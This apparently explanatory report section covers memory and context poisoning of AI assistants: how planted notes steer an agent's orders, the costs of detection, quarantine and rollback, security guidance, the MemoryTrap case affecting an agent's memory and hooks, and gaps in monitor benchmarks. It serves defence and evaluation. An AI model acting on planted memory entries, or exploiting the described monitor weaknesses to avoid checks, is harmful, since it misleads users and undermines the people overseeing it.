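| Ask the user | 25 | Nothing to undo, but it takes the user's time | (a check) |
| Replay orders without the entry | 40 | Nothing to undo | (a check) |
| Require approval for sensitive orders | 150 | Fully, apart from the delays | 7% |
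| Roll back the whole memory | 3,000 | Only if someone saved the current version | 60% |
| Retrain the model | 50,000 | Hardly | never, for a planted note |

Asking the user and replaying orders change *p* but don't stop an attack, so they are worth doing only if the result could change what the company does next. Retraining fails the test at any probability, because the note would stay in the memory and *H* would be zero.

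*H* also excludes any harm that a less disruptive step has already prevented. If quarantining the note stops the overpriced orders, only the harm from copies of the note in other entries can justify a rollback.

The rule leads to a different policy for rare actions with large consequences. Suppose a planted note could redirect a $50,000 payment, and having a person approve the payment costs $5. Approval is worthwhile if more than one such payment in 10,000 is fraudulent. The company should require approval for every such payment, without waiting for an alarm. This also protects against attacks that do all their damage in one action, before any evidence can build up.

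### Combining cheap and costly checks

Replaying enough orders to test an entry costs 40 dollars in this example, so doing it for all 10,000 assistants would cost 400,000 dollars. The company can instead run the cheap detector on all of them first, then run each further check only on the assistants still under suspicion.

After the detector flags an entry, the system looks up its source and keeps the alert only if the entry came from outside text. Suppose 90% of the planted notes and 10% of the harmless entries did. The system then asks the user whether they wanted the change, which keeps 90% of the remaining real alerts and 5% of the remaining false ones. Finally, it replays orders to see whether the entry affects them, which keeps 85% of the real alerts still left and 20% of the false ones.

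| Check | Assistants checked | Cost per check (dollars) | Real alerts left | False alerts left | Share real | Response now justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 10,000 | 0.01 | 6.7 | 999 | 0.7% | Log |
| Source of the entry | 1,006 | 0.10 | 6.0 | 100 | 6% | Quarantine the entry |
| Question to the user | 106 | 25 | 5.4 | 5 | 52% | Require approval |
| Replay | 10 | 40 | 4.6 | 1 | 82% | Roll back, if copies remain |

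The checks cost about 3,300 dollars in total. Run in sequence, they remove nearly all the false alerts but miss more than half of the ten attacks, because each check misses some. A company that quarantines entries after the source lookup still interrupts six of the ten.

These numbers assume that each check makes its mistakes independently of the others. In general, the chance that two checks both flag a harmless entry is

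$$P(\text{both wrong}) = P(\text{first wrong}) \times P(\text{second wrong} \mid \text{first wrong}).$$

If the checks rely on the same signal, the last factor can be close to 1. Suppose the company replaced the source lookup with another filter that checks the entry's wording, as the detector does. Both would probably flag a harmless sentence such as "This vendor is our preferred supplier." If the filter kept 80% of the false alerts instead of 10%, eight would remain instead of one, and only 37% of the final alerts would be real.

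The source lookup and the question can both fail if the user pasted in the vendor's text. The company also drops a case if an attacker gets past even one check. It should therefore put a random sample of the dismissed alerts through all the checks to see what kinds of attack it is missing.

### What the security guidance asks for

Current guidance recommends most of these responses but leaves the thresholds to the owner. OWASP (2025), a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes "Memory & Context Poisoning" in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Velida's *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents* quotes the entry's nine guidelines and compares them with his hobby project, an assistant for health data.

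Several of the guidelines match the steps above: scan new entries before saving them, record their source, quarantine suspected poisoning, keep snapshots for rollback, and have a person review high-risk actions. Two others limit the damage even if no detector works. Unverified entries should expire, and an agent shouldn't automatically treat its own output as trusted memory. The second also protects against benign drift, since it helps keep a summary from turning a remark into a rule. But expiry could remove a preference that matters only once a year, such as the December gifts, before the assistant needs it.

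Velida's project is an example of partial compliance. It stores each conversation separately and lets the user delete individual ones, but it has no snapshots, no expiry date for old conversations and no tests with planted messages.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems and defenses against them, lists memory as a target and recommends "Memory Hardening" to protect it. In the July 2026 version, this means recording the source of every update, keeping a history with known good versions, and quarantining or rolling back suspicious records. According to the catalog, content filters don't replace these measures. Owners should also watch for unusually frequent updates and for repeated updates that the agent writes itself. Ordinary maintenance can produce both, so such an alarm is a reason to investigate but doesn't identify an attacker.

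MITRE ATLAS suggests always asking the user to confirm the most consequential actions, and a separate threat guide from OWASP calls for explicit human approval when an agent uses tools for financial, medical or administrative functions. The OWASP guide also warns that attackers can flood reviewers with requests until they approve things in a hurry. It recommends limiting the number of notifications, automating low-risk approvals and sorting the rest by risk. A detector with 1,000 false alerts would overload reviewers in the same way if every alert went to a person.

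Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) places the main safeguard before storage. It recommends that a service save a memory only if it reflects the user's legitimate intent and carries a record of its source. Microsoft's more detailed guide, *Manage agentic memory safety*, advises owners to log every time a memory is created, read, changed or deleted, and to track where its content spread. It also suggests five measures of progress, including the average time to detect and fix a poisoned memory. None of the five counts false alarms, so a team could improve its detection time just by lowering the alarm threshold. The average also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed.

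### What a rollback loses

Restoring an old version of the memory removes everything the agent has saved since. Suppose the assistant saves five useful entries a day, and the company discovers the vendor's note 60 days after it arrived. Restoring the version from the day before the note arrived would delete 300 useful entries along with it. If the company had found the note after 16 days, it would lose 80. Faster detection therefore reduces the number of useful entries lost in recovery, as well as limiting the harm.

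The lost entries include corrections. If the user changed the delivery address last month, the restored memory contains the old one, and the assistant may send the next order there. The company can reduce the loss by saving the current memory before the rollback, then adding back the entries that came from the user's typed messages. This works only if the system recorded where each entry came from, and someone still has to review the entries with mixed sources.

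It is also hard to know which old version is clean. The behavior may have changed weeks after the note arrived, so a snapshot from just before the alarm could already contain the note. The date the agent wrote the note is a better guide than the date its behavior changed. Keeping snapshots for months also means keeping personal data, possibly including entries the user has deleted. Microsoft lists the tension between long logs and data minimization among the drawbacks of its approach.

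The damage may extend beyond the memory. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes MemoryTrap, a flaw that researchers at Cisco found in the coding agent Claude Code. A developer copied a software project and approved the agent's suggestion to install the project's required packages. Malicious content then got into the agent's persistent memory and its global settings for hooks, which are scripts that run automatically, so it could influence the agent in other projects and after a restart. Restoring only the memory would have left the hooks in place. Anthropic has since stopped Claude Code from including user memories in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model treats as most authoritative.

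A rollback can't cancel orders or payments either. The company also has to restart its behavior monitor, because the baseline may include weeks of orders that the note influenced.

### How to test a monitor

To set sensible thresholds, an owner needs test streams that combine genuine updates, benign drift and attacks. If the test contained only attacks, a monitor that labels every change an attack would get a perfect score. The streams should also include long stretches in which nothing changes. To show with 95% confidence that the average time between false alarms is at least 10,000 orders, a monitor has to process about 30,000 normal orders without an alarm, which would take four years with one assistant or a month with 50.

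The results should include the false alarm time, the detection delay and the share of changes missed, because accuracy figures depend on the share of cases that are attacks. In a test where half the assistants are poisoned, 87% of the alerts from the detector with 67% recall and a 10% false-positive rate would be real, compared with fewer than 1% among the 10,000 customers.

Small tests can't establish a low false-positive rate. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a detector must process about 3,000 harmless cases without a false alert. OWASP's *Agent Memory Guard* is an open-source tool that screens every read and write and can allow, redact, quarantine or block an entry. According to *Stop AI agents from being weaponized through their own memory (OWASP)*, the tool's benchmark has 40 hand-picked entries. Even if all 40 had been harmless and none had caused an alert, the true rate could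 still be as high as 7%.

False isolation should be reported separately and broken down by cause, because accepting a planted note does more harm than deleting a useful entry, and a single error rate would hide that difference.

Finally, the attackers should know how the monitor works, as in one test of CAPTURE, and be free to choose their pace. The advice on adversarial testing in MITRE ATLAS, which covers part of this, is to define success in advance, repeat the tests as threats evolve, and turn every confirmed failure into a permanent test.

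The table compares five existing tests with these requirements.

| Test | Kinds of change | Length | False alarm time and delay | False isolation | Attackers who adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPBench | Attacks | Two sessions per attack | No | No | No |
| MemoryDojo | Attacks among ordinary tasks | Up to 60 tasks | No | No | Partly: text tuned to the memory system |
| D-PREFGUARD | Updates and attacks | 12 to 20 turns | No | Partly: scores the choice of action | Yes |
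| Zhu and colleagues' aging test | Updates and benign drift | 50 to 200 sessions | No | Partly: separates types of memory failure | No attackers |
| Li's test of product and judge | Two harmless causes | 1,200 items | Partly: false alarms per stream | Yes | No attackers |

None of them meets all five requirements. Dash and colleagues designed MPBench to measure attacks, not monitors, and excluded better-informed attackers. D-PREFGUARD comes closest but lacks the long histories of the aging test, so a practical next step would be to plant attacks in the aging test's histories.

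The wider literature has similar gaps. Baek and colleagues examined 22 studies that attacked agents and published their materials, along with 11 security benchmarks. Long-running threats received less attention than attacks on prompts, memory and tools, and few studies tested defenses against attackers who adapt. The studies also measured success in different ways, and many didn't record enough of the agent's state for others to reproduce the results. Without that record, nobody can replay a disputed case to check whether the monitor's diagnosis was correct.
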